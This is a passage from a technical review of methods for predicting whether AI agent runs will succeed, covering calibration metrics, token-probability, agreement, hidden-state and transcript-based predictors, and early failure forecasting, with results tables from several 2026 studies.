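Pooling can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 0.7 chance of success. It makes 300 forecasts early in its runs, and 80% of these belong to runs that succeed. It makes another 100 late in its runs, and 40% of these belong to runs that succeed. The overall success rate is 70%, so TC-ECE is 0, even though the early forecasts are 10 percentage points too low and the late ones 30 points too high. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average forecast minus the success rate at each step number.

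The protocol compares each score with a baseline that uses only the current step number, not the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. Confidence intervals are computed by resampling whole runs, because all the forecasts in a run share one outcome.

The experiments applied the protocol to four models on three tasks: the question chains, HotpotQA with a limit of six steps, and ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. Each table cell gives TC-ECE, then AUROC.

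| Task and model | Stated chance of task success | Product of stated step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.046 / 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.021 / 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 / 0.293 | 0.093 / 0.662 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number beat the stated chance of success on both metrics. Failed runs tended to continue towards the limit, so a high step number suggested failure. The product probably also ranked runs fairly well because it falls with almost every step. Llama usually stated a lower chance of success for successful runs than for failed ones.

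The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same HotpotQA questions. It succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% against 65.7%) but was less well calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. Its runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number ranked them about as well as random guessing (AUROC 0.495). The model's stated chance of success ranked them better.

All four models became more overconfident towards the end of a run. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts on HotpotQA were 17 points too low after the first step and 32 points too high after the sixth. This is partly because runs on easier questions tend to finish early, so those that reach step six are mostly on hard questions. The agent does not lower its forecasts enough to account for this.

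Lin and colleagues also used labelled runs to rescale the stated chances of success, with a curve that could not reverse their order. For Llama, this reduced TC-ECE to below 0.001, but the rescaled scores had an AUROC of 0.498 because the best such curve was almost flat. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were enough to improve calibration in about three quarters of resamples, but AUROC hardly changed, however many labels were used.

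### Comparing the three kinds of score on the same runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared token probabilities, agreement and self-assessment on the same runs. The agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were 200 multi-turn problems from BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, and Tau2-Bench's retail (114 tasks), airline (50) and telecom (114) sets. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80%.

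The agent attempted each task once at temperature 0, where the model picks its most likely tokens, and three more times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. Every score was used to predict whether the temperature-0 run succeeded.

The token scores used only the words of each action, not the reasoning before it. One multiplied the token probabilities, another took their geometric mean, and a third measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few tokens. Bouchard and Chauhan then combined the step scores by taking the first, last, smallest or average value.

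For self-assessment, the model read the transcript up to its last action and judged whether it had succeeded. One version, P(True), used the probability the model gave to the word "TRUE". The other asked the model for a yes-or-no verdict and the probability that the verdict was right.

Agreement can mean several things for an agent. Action-set consistency compares the kinds of action that two runs used:

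agreement = kinds of action in both runs / kinds of action in either run

It averages this agreement over the three extra runs. If one run looked up a booking, cancelled it and messaged the customer, while another looked up the booking, messaged the customer and handed the case to a person, they share two of four kinds of action, so their agreement is 0.5. The measure ignores order, repetition and arguments, so a run that cancelled the wrong booking could agree perfectly with one that cancelled the right one.

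Trajectory equivalence compares outcomes instead. A separate model, Gemini Flash-Lite, reads two transcripts and decides whether they reach the same result for the customer, without assessing whether that result is correct. The score is the share of the three extra runs that the model considers equivalent to the first. On pairs whose equivalence could be determined from the final database, the model identified 93% of the equivalent pairs, and 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were in fact equivalent.

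The table gives each family's cost and its average AUROC across model-dataset pairs, using the family's best-performing score for each pair.

| Family | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average of best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement in actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement in final messages | 3 | 6, to a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
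| Trajectory equivalence | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These averages favour families with many variants, because the best variant is picked after the test results are known. Token probabilities came second to last even with 12 variants. Trajectory equivalence is a single score, so its 0.686 does not benefit from this selection.

### The wrong rule can reverse the ranking

For token probabilities, the choice of aggregation rule mattered more than the choice of score. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the action's probability had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over turns, but only 0.228 when taken from the first turn alone. Across the combinations Bouchard and Chauhan tested, 91 of 240 token-score results had an AUROC below 0.5. Most of these could be due to chance, but 21 had confidence intervals entirely below 0.5.

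Run length may explain some of the reversals. The minimum over many turns tends to be lower than the minimum over a few, so taking the minimum gives long runs lower scores. For gpt-4o-mini on retail, successful runs were shorter than failed ones (11.1 turns against 15.7), and the smallest geometric-mean probability had an AUROC of 0.72. On telecom, successful runs were longer (16.1 turns against 14.1), and its AUROC was only 0.24. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3.5-9B's successful runs on telecom were much shorter than its failed ones, yet this score had an AUROC of only 0.51.

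Bouchard and Chauhan also tried more elaborate rules, adapted from a published method called SAUP, that weight each step by its position or by how far the run had drifted from the original request. These rules had average AUROCs of about 0.43 on Tau2-Bench, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule. SAUP takes a different kind of log as input, so these results do not show that the original method fails.

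### Counting turns is a strong baseline

Bouchard and Chauhan separately report how well the number of turns predicts success on Tau2-Bench. Averaging the published results over the 15 combinations of model and task set makes it possible to compare single scores that someone could choose in advance.

| Score | Extra cost | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the last action | None | 0.53 |
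| P(True) | One model call | 0.59 |
| Action-set consistency | Three runs | 0.64 |
| Fewer turns | None | 0.66 |
| Trajectory equivalence | Three runs and three model calls | 0.68 |

Trajectory equivalence did only slightly better than the turn count, which takes no extra computation. Combining them may still help, since agreement between runs and run length are different kinds of evidence, but Bouchard and Chauhan did not test combinations.

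The table leaves out BFCL-v4, where self-assessment did best. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 there, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Models that succeeded more often were not always better at assessing themselves. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both solved 74% of the airline tasks, but their P(True) AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66. These two figures are imprecise because each model had only 13 failures.

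None of these scores is a reliable probability without adjustment. The ECE of P(True) ranged from 0.10 to 0.56, and the ECE of trajectory equivalence ranged from 0.07 to 0.43. On BFCL-v4, gpt-oss-20b had an average token confidence of about 0.94 but solved only 5% of the tasks.

### When agreement indicates success

Agreement between runs depends partly on how hard the task is. On Tau2-Bench, trajectory equivalence averaged 0.96 for tasks that the agent solved in all four runs, and 0.40 both for tasks it solved in only some runs and for tasks it never solved. Much of the AUROC of trajectory equivalence may therefore come from separating the tasks that the agent always solves from the rest.

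It can also help to compare attempts at the same task, unlike a score that knows only the task's difficulty. The judge called two successful runs equivalent 95% of the time, a success and a failure 22% of the time, and two failures 40% of the time. If these rates apply to every task, the expected agreement of a run with another attempt depends on the agent's success rate on the task:

| Success rate on the task | Agreement of a successful run | Agreement of a failed run |
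|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Successful runs agree more with the other runs when the agent succeeds on more than about 20% of its attempts; below that rate, failed runs do. This fits gpt-4o-mini's result on telecom, where it solved 11% of the tasks and trajectory equivalence had an AUROC of 0.342. The rates are averages over several agents, so the threshold will vary between agents. Bouchard and Chauhan do not report a within-task AUROC, which would test this directly.

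### Extra runs dominate the cost

Three extra runs make each task cost about four times as much, while the trajectory-equivalence judge adds only $0.002 per task. On Tau2-Bench, one extra run gave an average AUROC of 0.63 and three gave 0.68, so the first extra run accounts for most of the gain over guessing.

Resampling only the agent's next action would take less compute than repeating whole runs, because nothing has to be executed. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this at 647 points in gpt-4o-mini's airline runs, with five samples at each point. The best AUROC was 0.588, based on only 12 successful runs.

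Repeated runs also need an environment that can be reset. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a run that deletes a file or sends a message changes the situation being measured. Agreement between runs is therefore easiest to use in a sandbox, or where someone already plans to make several attempts and choose one.

### The same confidence after a search and after running code

The reliability of an agent's stated confidence may depend on which tools it used. A pilot study in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, made agents severely overconfident, while tools for checking work, such as a code interpreter, reduced miscalibration.

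They attribute the difference to the feedback. Code gives the same result each time and can expose a mistake, while search results can be wrong or irrelevant without any sign of it. The news page with the wrong date for *Cry Pretty* is an example.

This suggests that tool type could be a useful execution feature. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 after every task, but is right 60% of the time when it relied on a search and 85% of the time when it ran code. With equal numbers of both, a calibrator that sees only the stated confidence would learn to forecast 0.725, which is wrong by 12.5 points either way. A logistic calibrator could correct this with one extra term:

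z = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c)) + v × S

Here c is the stated confidence, and S is 1 if the agent relied on a search and 0 if it ran code. In this example, v would be about −1.3. If the effect of a search also depends on the stated confidence, the calibrator would need another term that multiplies S by the log-odds of c.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration has no such feature. One would have to be defined by what the tool does, because agents in smolagents write Python even to search the web. A feature that only checked whether the agent had run code would put nearly every run in the same group.

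Tool type can also be a proxy for task type. Agents search for obscure facts and run code for calculations, so a difference in success rates between runs that use search and runs that use code may reflect the questions more than the tools. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without each tool, and compare its accuracy and stated confidence.

An agent that runs code can still check the wrong thing. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, some wrong patches passed the agents' own tests.

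Another approach is to retrain the agent with reinforcement learning, as Xuan and colleagues did, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. They report that the improved calibration carried over from a local training environment to noisy web searches and to mathematics. A calibrator fitted to the original agent's runs would need new labelled runs from the retrained agent, because its correction for searches could make that agent's confidence too low.

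## Predictors that read hidden states or the transcript

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) needs the probabilities that a model assigned to its own tokens. People who run an open model themselves can also read the hidden states from which it computes those probabilities, but users of a closed model often have only the text of the run.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla predict success from hidden states. They also rebuild HTC as a baseline, which tests it outside the group that proposed it.

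### Measuring how a hidden state moves

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates every token's hidden state, a vector that may contain 5,120 numbers. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token, but the probability of the one token chosen preserves very little of the information in that vector.

Mammen and colleagues recorded the agents' runs and then fed the text back through the same model to recompute the hidden states. Their first method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD), describes how the state changes between points such as the end of the agent's reasoning, its action and the feedback it receives. It uses two distances between neighbouring states hₜ and hₜ₊₁:

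cosine displacement = 1 − (hₜ · hₜ₊₁) / (‖hₜ‖ × ‖hₜ₊₁‖)

relative displacement = ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖ / ‖hₜ‖

The first measures a change of direction and the second the size of the change. LTD also computes path efficiency, the straight-line distance from the first state to the last divided by the total distance travelled:

path efficiency = ‖h_T − h₁‖ / (‖h₂ − h₁‖ + … + ‖h_T − h_{T−1}‖)

Here are two invented runs, with hidden states of only two numbers:

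| | Steady run | Run that turns back |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) |
| Cosine displacements | 0, 0 | 0.29, 0.29 |
| Relative displacements | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.71 |
| Path efficiency | 1 | 0 |

Low path efficiency may partly reflect the number of steps in a run, though it seems to indicate backtracking, which HTC doesn't measure. If the states at all T steps are about equally far from one another, path efficiency is about 1/(T − 1), so longer runs get lower values whatever the agent did.

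LTD summarises such quantities in 28 features and feeds these to a logistic regression. The study's main text and appendix describe the features differently, so another group could not rebuild LTD exactly.

The second method, the Action Representation Probe (ARP), uses the hidden states themselves and ignores how they change. It takes the last-layer state at the final token of each action, except the closing "submit" command, and averages these vectors over the run. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions in which the averages vary most across the training runs. Logistic regression turns a run's 64 coordinates into a probability, which is then rescaled without changing the order of the runs.

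### HTC against a one-variable model

The tasks came from InterCode, a suite in which agents run code and see the results. There were 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks, with a limit of ten turns per attempt. Three small coding models (Qwen-14B, Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-6.7B) attempted each task once, always choosing the most likely token. This gave about 6,500 runs before Mammen and colleagues removed some that they could not replay faithfully. Automatic checks determined success, so the labels don't depend on a judge model.

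The simplest baseline is a one-variable logistic model, which fits a slope and an intercept to a run's average token probability. It can learn the base rate, so any gain HTC makes over it must come from the other features. Every method used the same five-fold split.

Each cell gives AUROC, then the Brier score. The constant forecast is the success rate.

| Agent and tasks (success rate) | Constant | Mean token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
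|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, Bash (33.5%) | 0.5 / 0.223 | 0.627 / 0.218 | 0.743 / 0.196 | 0.761 / 0.183 | 0.814 / 0.162 |
| Qwen-14B, SQL (71.3%) | 0.5 / 0.205 | 0.624 / 0.197 | 0.743 / 0.176 | 0.771 / 0.169 | 0.842 / 0.144 |
| Qwen-14B, Python (51.0%) | 0.5 / 0.250 | 0.555 / 0.247 | 0.655 / 0.231 | 0.646 / 0.234 | 0.711 / 0.216 |
| Qwen-7B, Bash (30.3%) | 0.5 / 0.211 | 0.510 / 0.216 | 0.575 / 0.221 | 0.629 / 0.212 | 0.704 / 0.190 |
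| Qwen-7B, SQL (67.4%) | 0.5 / 0.220 | 0.702 / 0.197 | 0.800 / 0.164 | 0.786 / 0.171 | 0.837 / 0.151 |
| Qwen-7B, Python (47.3%) | 0.5 / 0.249 | 0.509 / 0.249 | 0.684 / 0.222 | 0.659 / 0.229 | 0.718 / 0.214 |
| DeepSeek, Bash (22.5%) | 0.5 / 0.174 | 0.482 / 0.175 | 0.698 / 0.165 | 0.727 / 0.162 | 0.650 / 0.167 |
| DeepSeek, SQL (50.0%) | 0.5 / 0.250 | 0.454 / 0.251 | 0.726 / 0.211 | 0.624 / 0.239 | 0.788 / 0.187 |
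| DeepSeek, Python (35.6%) | 0.5 / 0.229 | 0.520 / 0.230 | 0.645 / 0.218 | 0.670 / 0.211 | 0.784 / 0.179 |

HTC ranks runs better than the one-variable model in all nine settings. Its AUROC is higher by 0.065 to 0.272, and averages 0.70 against 0.55. This is good evidence that HTC's other features help.

The smallest gain, for Qwen-7B on Bash, could be due to chance, because there were only about 60 successes and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045. HTC's Brier score in that setting was worse than those of the one-variable model and the constant forecast. Averaged over all nine settings, HTC's Brier score was 0.023 better than the constant forecast's.

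HTC did not reliably beat the one-variable model on ECE, and did worse in five settings. HTC's lowest ECEs were 0.002 and 0.006, for DeepSeek on Python and Bash, but its AUROC there was close to 0.5, so it had learned little more than the success rate.

The rebuilt HTC used a ridge penalty and kept all 48 features. The lasso version did better in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, so these results may understate what HTC can do. The results also don't show where the improvement comes from. Some of HTC's features depend on how many steps the agent took and how much it wrote, and Mammen and colleagues did not report a baseline that uses only the number of steps.

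### Do hidden states add anything?

LTD and HTC both had an average AUROC of 0.697, and LTD was ahead in five of the nine settings. ARP averaged 0.761 and beat HTC in every setting except DeepSeek on Bash, where it had to fit 64 weights to about 160 training runs, only about 36 of them successful.

As Mammen and colleagues emphasise, one or the other of their two methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in every setting, but a user would have to know in advance which one to use.

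*Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on factual questions in which hidden states had no clear advantage. On the base model's runs, HTC had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.741, 0.745 and 0.773 for three predictors that used hidden states or the predictions of intermediate layers.

Part of ARP's AUROC may also come from recognizing which tasks are hard. The hidden state at the end of an SQL query reflects what the query is about, so a probe can learn that questions about certain databases are hard. Many of the SQL tasks share a database, and Mammen and colleagues balanced the folds by outcome but don't mention keeping each database in a single fold. For each of the three models, ARP's AUROC was highest on SQL, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

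In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a hidden-state probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round of a crafting game, when the record contained little besides the task and one action. A useful baseline would be the same probe applied to the task description alone.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same task would be a stricter test, but these data contain only one deterministic run per task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed hidden states from two other models that had attempted 500 tasks ten times each. Early in a run, the probes barely distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task, but they improved later. A predictor can also compare a run with labelled runs of the same task, as the learned encoder Precog-RM does in *Divergent Paths* (2026).

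The study did not test models with more than 14 billion parameters or runs longer than ten turns.

### Estimating success from the text of a run

If an agent reveals neither log-probabilities nor hidden states, another model can still read its transcript. Asking that model for one overall probability usually gives a number that is much too high. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, have it judge the requirements of the task one at a time:

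1. A model starts from the claim that the agent completed its task and splits it into smaller claims. Each should be necessary, and together they should be sufficient. The model may also restate a general claim in terms of the specific task.
2. The model attaches evidence from the run to each claim at the end of a branch (a leaf). It cites the relevant steps and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it, or leaving it unverified.
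3. In a separate call for each leaf, a model estimates the probability that the claim is true, using the evidence and a shortened transcript.
4. The product of the leaf probabilities is the confidence in the whole run.

In one example, an agent has to fix a function that leaves out the last number when it computes an average. One leaf might be the claim that the corrected loop processes every number exactly once. A test that produces the expected output supports this claim, but it remains partly unverified because the agent abandoned an attempt to run the project's full test suite.

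This product covers requirements of the final result, not steps, so a repaired error shouldn't lower it, but sometimes it does. One agent tried to create a support case with an invalid status, received an error, corrected the value and completed the task. The graph recorded the error but not the correction. The claim that the agent had followed the system's rules therefore received a probability of 0.10, and the confidence in the whole run fell to 0.08.

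### Better calibration, weak ranking

King and colleagues tested the method on 900 runs from SWE-bench Verified, 975 from EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows with many tools) and 219 from SkillsBench (long tasks with written instructions). For SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, they kept only the harder tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, and each model attempted each task once.

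The baselines were:

- a single stated probability;
- a single stated probability, with advice to reason through smaller claims;
- the share of ten true-or-false verdicts that were "true";
- the average token probability (a geometric mean) of the agent's last action, as computed by a second, open model.

Each cell gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The estimates come from Qwen-3.8 27B except in the last row.

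| Method | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Stated probability with advice | 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.63 |
| Ten verdicts | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.44 / 0.60 |
| Second model's token probability | 0.10 / 0.21 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.28 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.28 / 0.46 |
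| Confidence reasoning graph | 0.09 / 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.24 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.24 / 0.65 |
| Confidence reasoning graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 / 0.23 / 0.62 | 0.24 / 0.29 / 0.67 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.65 |

The graphs greatly reduce overconfidence, especially on EnterpriseOps-Gym, but they don't reliably rank runs better. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen's graphs had a lower AUROC than the model's own stated probability, and the difference is larger than chance would easily explain. The graphs also had a lower AUROC on runs from Claude Code (0.54 against 0.64), though their ECE was still better (0.11 against 0.19).

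Always forecasting each agent's success rate would give Brier scores of about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25 on the three benchmarks, almost the same as those of the best graphs. King and colleagues also report a measure of how useful a score is for deciding whether to accept an answer. On this measure, a success scored c counts as c, and a failure scored c counts as c + ln(1 − c). The graphs averaged 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14, while the constant forecast would average about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. It is therefore hard to justify their claim that the method works while "retaining strong discrimination". However, the method is not given the success rate, and Qwen's average forecasts (0.70, 0.39 and 0.48) were very close to the actual rates (0.73, 0.39 and 0.49).

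Much of the improvement comes from multiplying the leaf probabilities. Ten leaves at 0.95 give a product of 0.60, so a long list of requirements lowers the overall estimate even when the model is very confident about each one. On 192 development runs from EnterpriseOps-Gym, averaging the leaf probabilities gave an ECE of 0.51 and an AUROC of 0.71, while multiplying them gave an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.67.

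The product can also be too low. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average forecast on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 0.15, although 39% of the runs succeeded. Three judging models rated GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs as more faithful to the original claim than Qwen's, so good calibration here doesn't require a better decomposition.

The baselines still had higher ECE than the graphs after temperature scaling fitted to labelled development runs. But temperature scaling has no intercept to shift the stated probabilities up or down, and they needed that shift on a benchmark where only 39% of runs succeed.

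### Log-probabilities from a second model

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, recover log-probabilities for closed agents by giving the agent's context and proposed action to a small open model. This model generates little or nothing. It computes how probable the action would have been if it had written the action itself, or how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether the action is correct. They use four scores:

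- The verdict is the probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1.
- Teacher forcing is the log-probability of the values in the call, such as a date or an order number.
- Request-PMI is the same log-probability minus what it would be if the model could not see the user's request.
- Tool-choice competition measures whether the model prefers the chosen tool to similar ones.

Suppose a booking agent fills in "economy" and "seat 14C". The second model might give "economy" a probability of 0.80 with the request and 0.75 without it, because economy is the usual choice. It might give "seat 14C" a probability of 0.50 with the request and 0.001 without it. Teacher forcing scores "economy" higher. Request-PMI scores the seat higher, at ln(0.50 / 0.001) = 6.2 compared with ln(0.80 / 0.75) = 0.06 for "economy", because the seat clearly comes from the request.

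These scores predict whether a single action is correct. On xLAM, a set of function calls, request-PMI had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 for three agents and beat each agent's stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28. Agreement between repeated calls predicted correctness poorly for two other agents, because 94 to 96% of their repeated calls were identical.

No score works for every kind of mistake. When a task withheld an argument the call needed, the verdict's AUROC was 0.517, close to chance. Teacher forcing can even score a wrong call higher than a correct one, because a default value may be more probable than the unusual value the user wanted. The second model needs no training, but Zhao and colleagues warn that users need labelled actions to find out whether a high score indicates a correct or an incorrect action in their setting.

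A failed run can contain correct actions, so these AUROCs are weak evidence of how well the scores predict whether a whole run succeeds. When Zhao and colleagues combined action scores to predict task success, the AUROC was 0.64 on a set of Bash tasks but only 0.39 to 0.47 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. Run length alone had an AUROC of 0.61 on AppWorld. King and colleagues also got low AUROCs, between 0.46 and 0.62, from eight ways of combining a second model's token probabilities.

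Showing the scores to the agent as it worked raised its success rate on the Bash tasks from 39.9% to 51.8%, while showing it random numbers raised it to 44.0%. On AppWorld, the scores raised its success rate from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%, so the benefit there did not come from the information in the scores.

### Access, labels and computing cost

| Method | What it must be able to read | Labelled data | Extra model use |
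|---|---|---|---|
| HTC | The agent's token log-probabilities | A few hundred runs | None |
| LTD and ARP | The agent's hidden states | About 160 to 810 training runs per agent and task set in the published test | None if the software saves the states; otherwise one replay of the run |
| Confidence reasoning graph | The text of the run | None for fitting; labelled runs helped in developing the prompts | Several calls to build the graph, then one per leaf |
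| Log-probabilities from a second model | The context, tool descriptions and action | Some actions, to fix the direction of each score | One or two short passes per action for each score |

Mammen and colleagues call their methods "zero-overhead" because the model computes its hidden states anyway, and applying ARP to a hidden state takes under 0.05 milliseconds. But fast serving software normally discards these states, so using them requires modifying the software or replaying the run. With Qwen, a confidence reasoning graph costs $0.04 to $0.07 per run, while the runs themselves cost $0.15 to $1.06 on average. A second model takes about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds to score an action and can do so while the tool runs.

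The AUROCs of ARP and the graphs are not comparable. ARP's average of 0.76 comes from small models on short coding tasks of every difficulty, while the graphs were tested on runs by much stronger agents, mostly on tasks selected for being hard. Removing easy tasks narrows the range of difficulty, which lowers the AUROC of any score that partly tracks difficulty.

For a closed agent, the choice of predictor depends mainly on whether labelled runs are available. With a few hundred, it would take little compute to ask a model for one probability per run and rescale it with a slope and an intercept. This would correct the overall level of the probabilities and keep the AUROC of 0.66 that stated probabilities reached on SWE-bench Verified. King and colleagues did not test this baseline. The graphs are most useful for a new agent or a new kind of task, when nobody yet knows how often the agent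 succeeds.

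## Predicting the outcome before the run ends

A confidence score for a finished run helps someone decide whether to trust the answer, but it comes too late to save computing time, which a forecast partway through could do. How early a forecast is useful depends on when the run loses its chance of success, when evidence of this appears in the record, and when that evidence is reliable enough to justify stopping.

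These moments can be far apart. When the agent in the *Cry Pretty* example read the page with the wrong date, the record showed no sign of trouble, and the run could still have succeeded if the agent had checked a second source.

### A longer prefix cannot make the best forecast worse

Zhang and colleagues suggest applying their features to prefixes. A prefix is the part of a run available up to a given step. Their proposition that more information cannot raise the lowest achievable Brier score also covers runs in progress. If hₜ is the complete record up to step t, then

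E[Var(Y | hₜ₊₁)] ≤ E[Var(Y | hₜ)],

because the longer record contains the shorter one.

The inequality sets no minimum on how much an early prefix reveals. If half of all runs succeed, the lowest Brier score before the first step is 0.25. That score could fall almost to zero after one step or stay at 0.25 until the last step without violating the inequality.

It also applies to complete records, but not to every summary of them. Holistic Trajectory Calibration summarizes a prefix of the run in 48 features, including last-step confidence. After step 10, that value replaces the one from step 9, so the features of the longer prefix don't contain those of the shorter one. The method's forecast could therefore get worse as a run continues, even with unlimited training data. Only experiments can show how early a forecast becomes useful.

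### Restarting failed runs to see where they lost their chance

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from intermediate points of its own failed runs. They wanted to estimate the value of each prefix,

V(hₜ) = P(Y = 1 | hₜ, the remaining steps),

which is the chance that the same agent succeeds if it continues from there. An ideal predictor would report exactly this number after step t.

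To estimate it, they:

1. started a fresh copy of the software environment and repeated the recorded commands up to step t, checking that the outputs and changed files matched the recording;
2. gave the agent the recorded messages up to that point and let it continue with its remaining steps and a new random seed;
3. ran the task's tests on the resulting patch;
4. repeated this many times and took the share of successes.

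They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. If the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two of these steps, they searched the steps in between. They used an average of 331 continuations per run.

The decisive step is the one where V, after smoothing, falls the most. The point of no return is the earliest step from which an upper confidence limit on V stays below 0.15.

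The selection of runs limits what the results can show. The agent, a Qwen3.6-27B model in a simple framework with a limit of 100 steps, attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. Shen and colleagues kept only failed runs on the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times. They chose 64 of these runs, at most three per task, and could exactly reproduce 47, which came from 18 tasks.

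Most of the agent's failed runs (224 of 380, by the published counts) were attempts at tasks it never solved. Such a run has little chance of success from the start, and knowing the task is enough to predict its outcome.

In the 47 runs, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of them, it came no later than the agent's first edit. It was usually an ordinary step, such as reading a file. In one attempt at a matplotlib task, nine of 32 continuations from after step 5 succeeded, but none of 32 from after step 6 did. The agent's only action in step 6 was to search for a file, but it also wrongly concluded which class contained the bug.

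The 28% is a rough figure. In 30 of the 47 runs, V fell gradually, so no single step accounted for most of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known decisive step, it found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. V also falls partly because the agent is running out of steps. When they repeated the first screening of ten runs with a full budget, the decisive step moved more than three steps later in four of the runs. The point of no return, a more robust measure, came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

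### Visible warnings often come too late

Shen and colleagues also recorded the first explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit, such as an error traceback or a failing test. Forty of the 47 runs had one. The other seven failed silently, in most cases because the agent submitted a patch that didn't fix the problem.

Even the visible signals came late. In the published data for the 40 runs, the first signal appeared a median of 58% of the way through the run, and in 24 runs it appeared after the point of no return. In two of these 24, V was already below the limit at the start. A monitor that stops runs at such a signal could still avoid the remaining steps, but it would often be too late to rescue the run. It would also stop many successful runs, since error signals are common in those too.

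Reading the transcript more carefully didn't solve the problem. Shen and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the complete runs and asked them to mark the first mistake. Only seven of the 162 steps they marked coincided with the largest fall in V. At 64 of the 95 distinct steps tested, V didn't fall at all. Two of the models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. All four models could see the whole run, whereas a predictor in mid-run sees only part of it. But naming the exact step is harder than predicting whether a run will fail, so these results don't rule out useful early forecasts.

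### In web research, stated confidence helps mainly at the end

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well agents' confidence at different points in a run predicted success. Five open-weight models, ranging from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, answered questions by searching the web and reading pages. They were given 200 questions from BrowseComp (which asks for facts that are hard to find online), 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt.

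Li and colleagues also ran three of the models on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over models. For web research, it is also averaged over the three question sets.

| Share of the run completed | 20% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, all five models | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Web research, the three models also run on TerminalBench | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
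| TerminalBench, the same three models | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

In web research, agents' stated confidence predicted success only slightly better than guessing until near the end of the run. Token probabilities and classifiers that combined five confidence scores did no better. At the halfway point, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at that point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with an average failure rate of 62%.

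The early results may be weak partly because of what the agents were asked. In the main tests, they rated how likely the next tool call was to return useful information, not how likely they were to succeed, and a run can contain many useful searches and still fail. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with one model on the two BrowseComp sets. One had the agent estimate its chance of success before each tool call, and the other used a separate model call after each step. Both again gave weak early prediction and a sharp rise at the end. However, both asked about success along the current path, and an agent that rates its current path as unlikely to succeed may still expect to find a better one.

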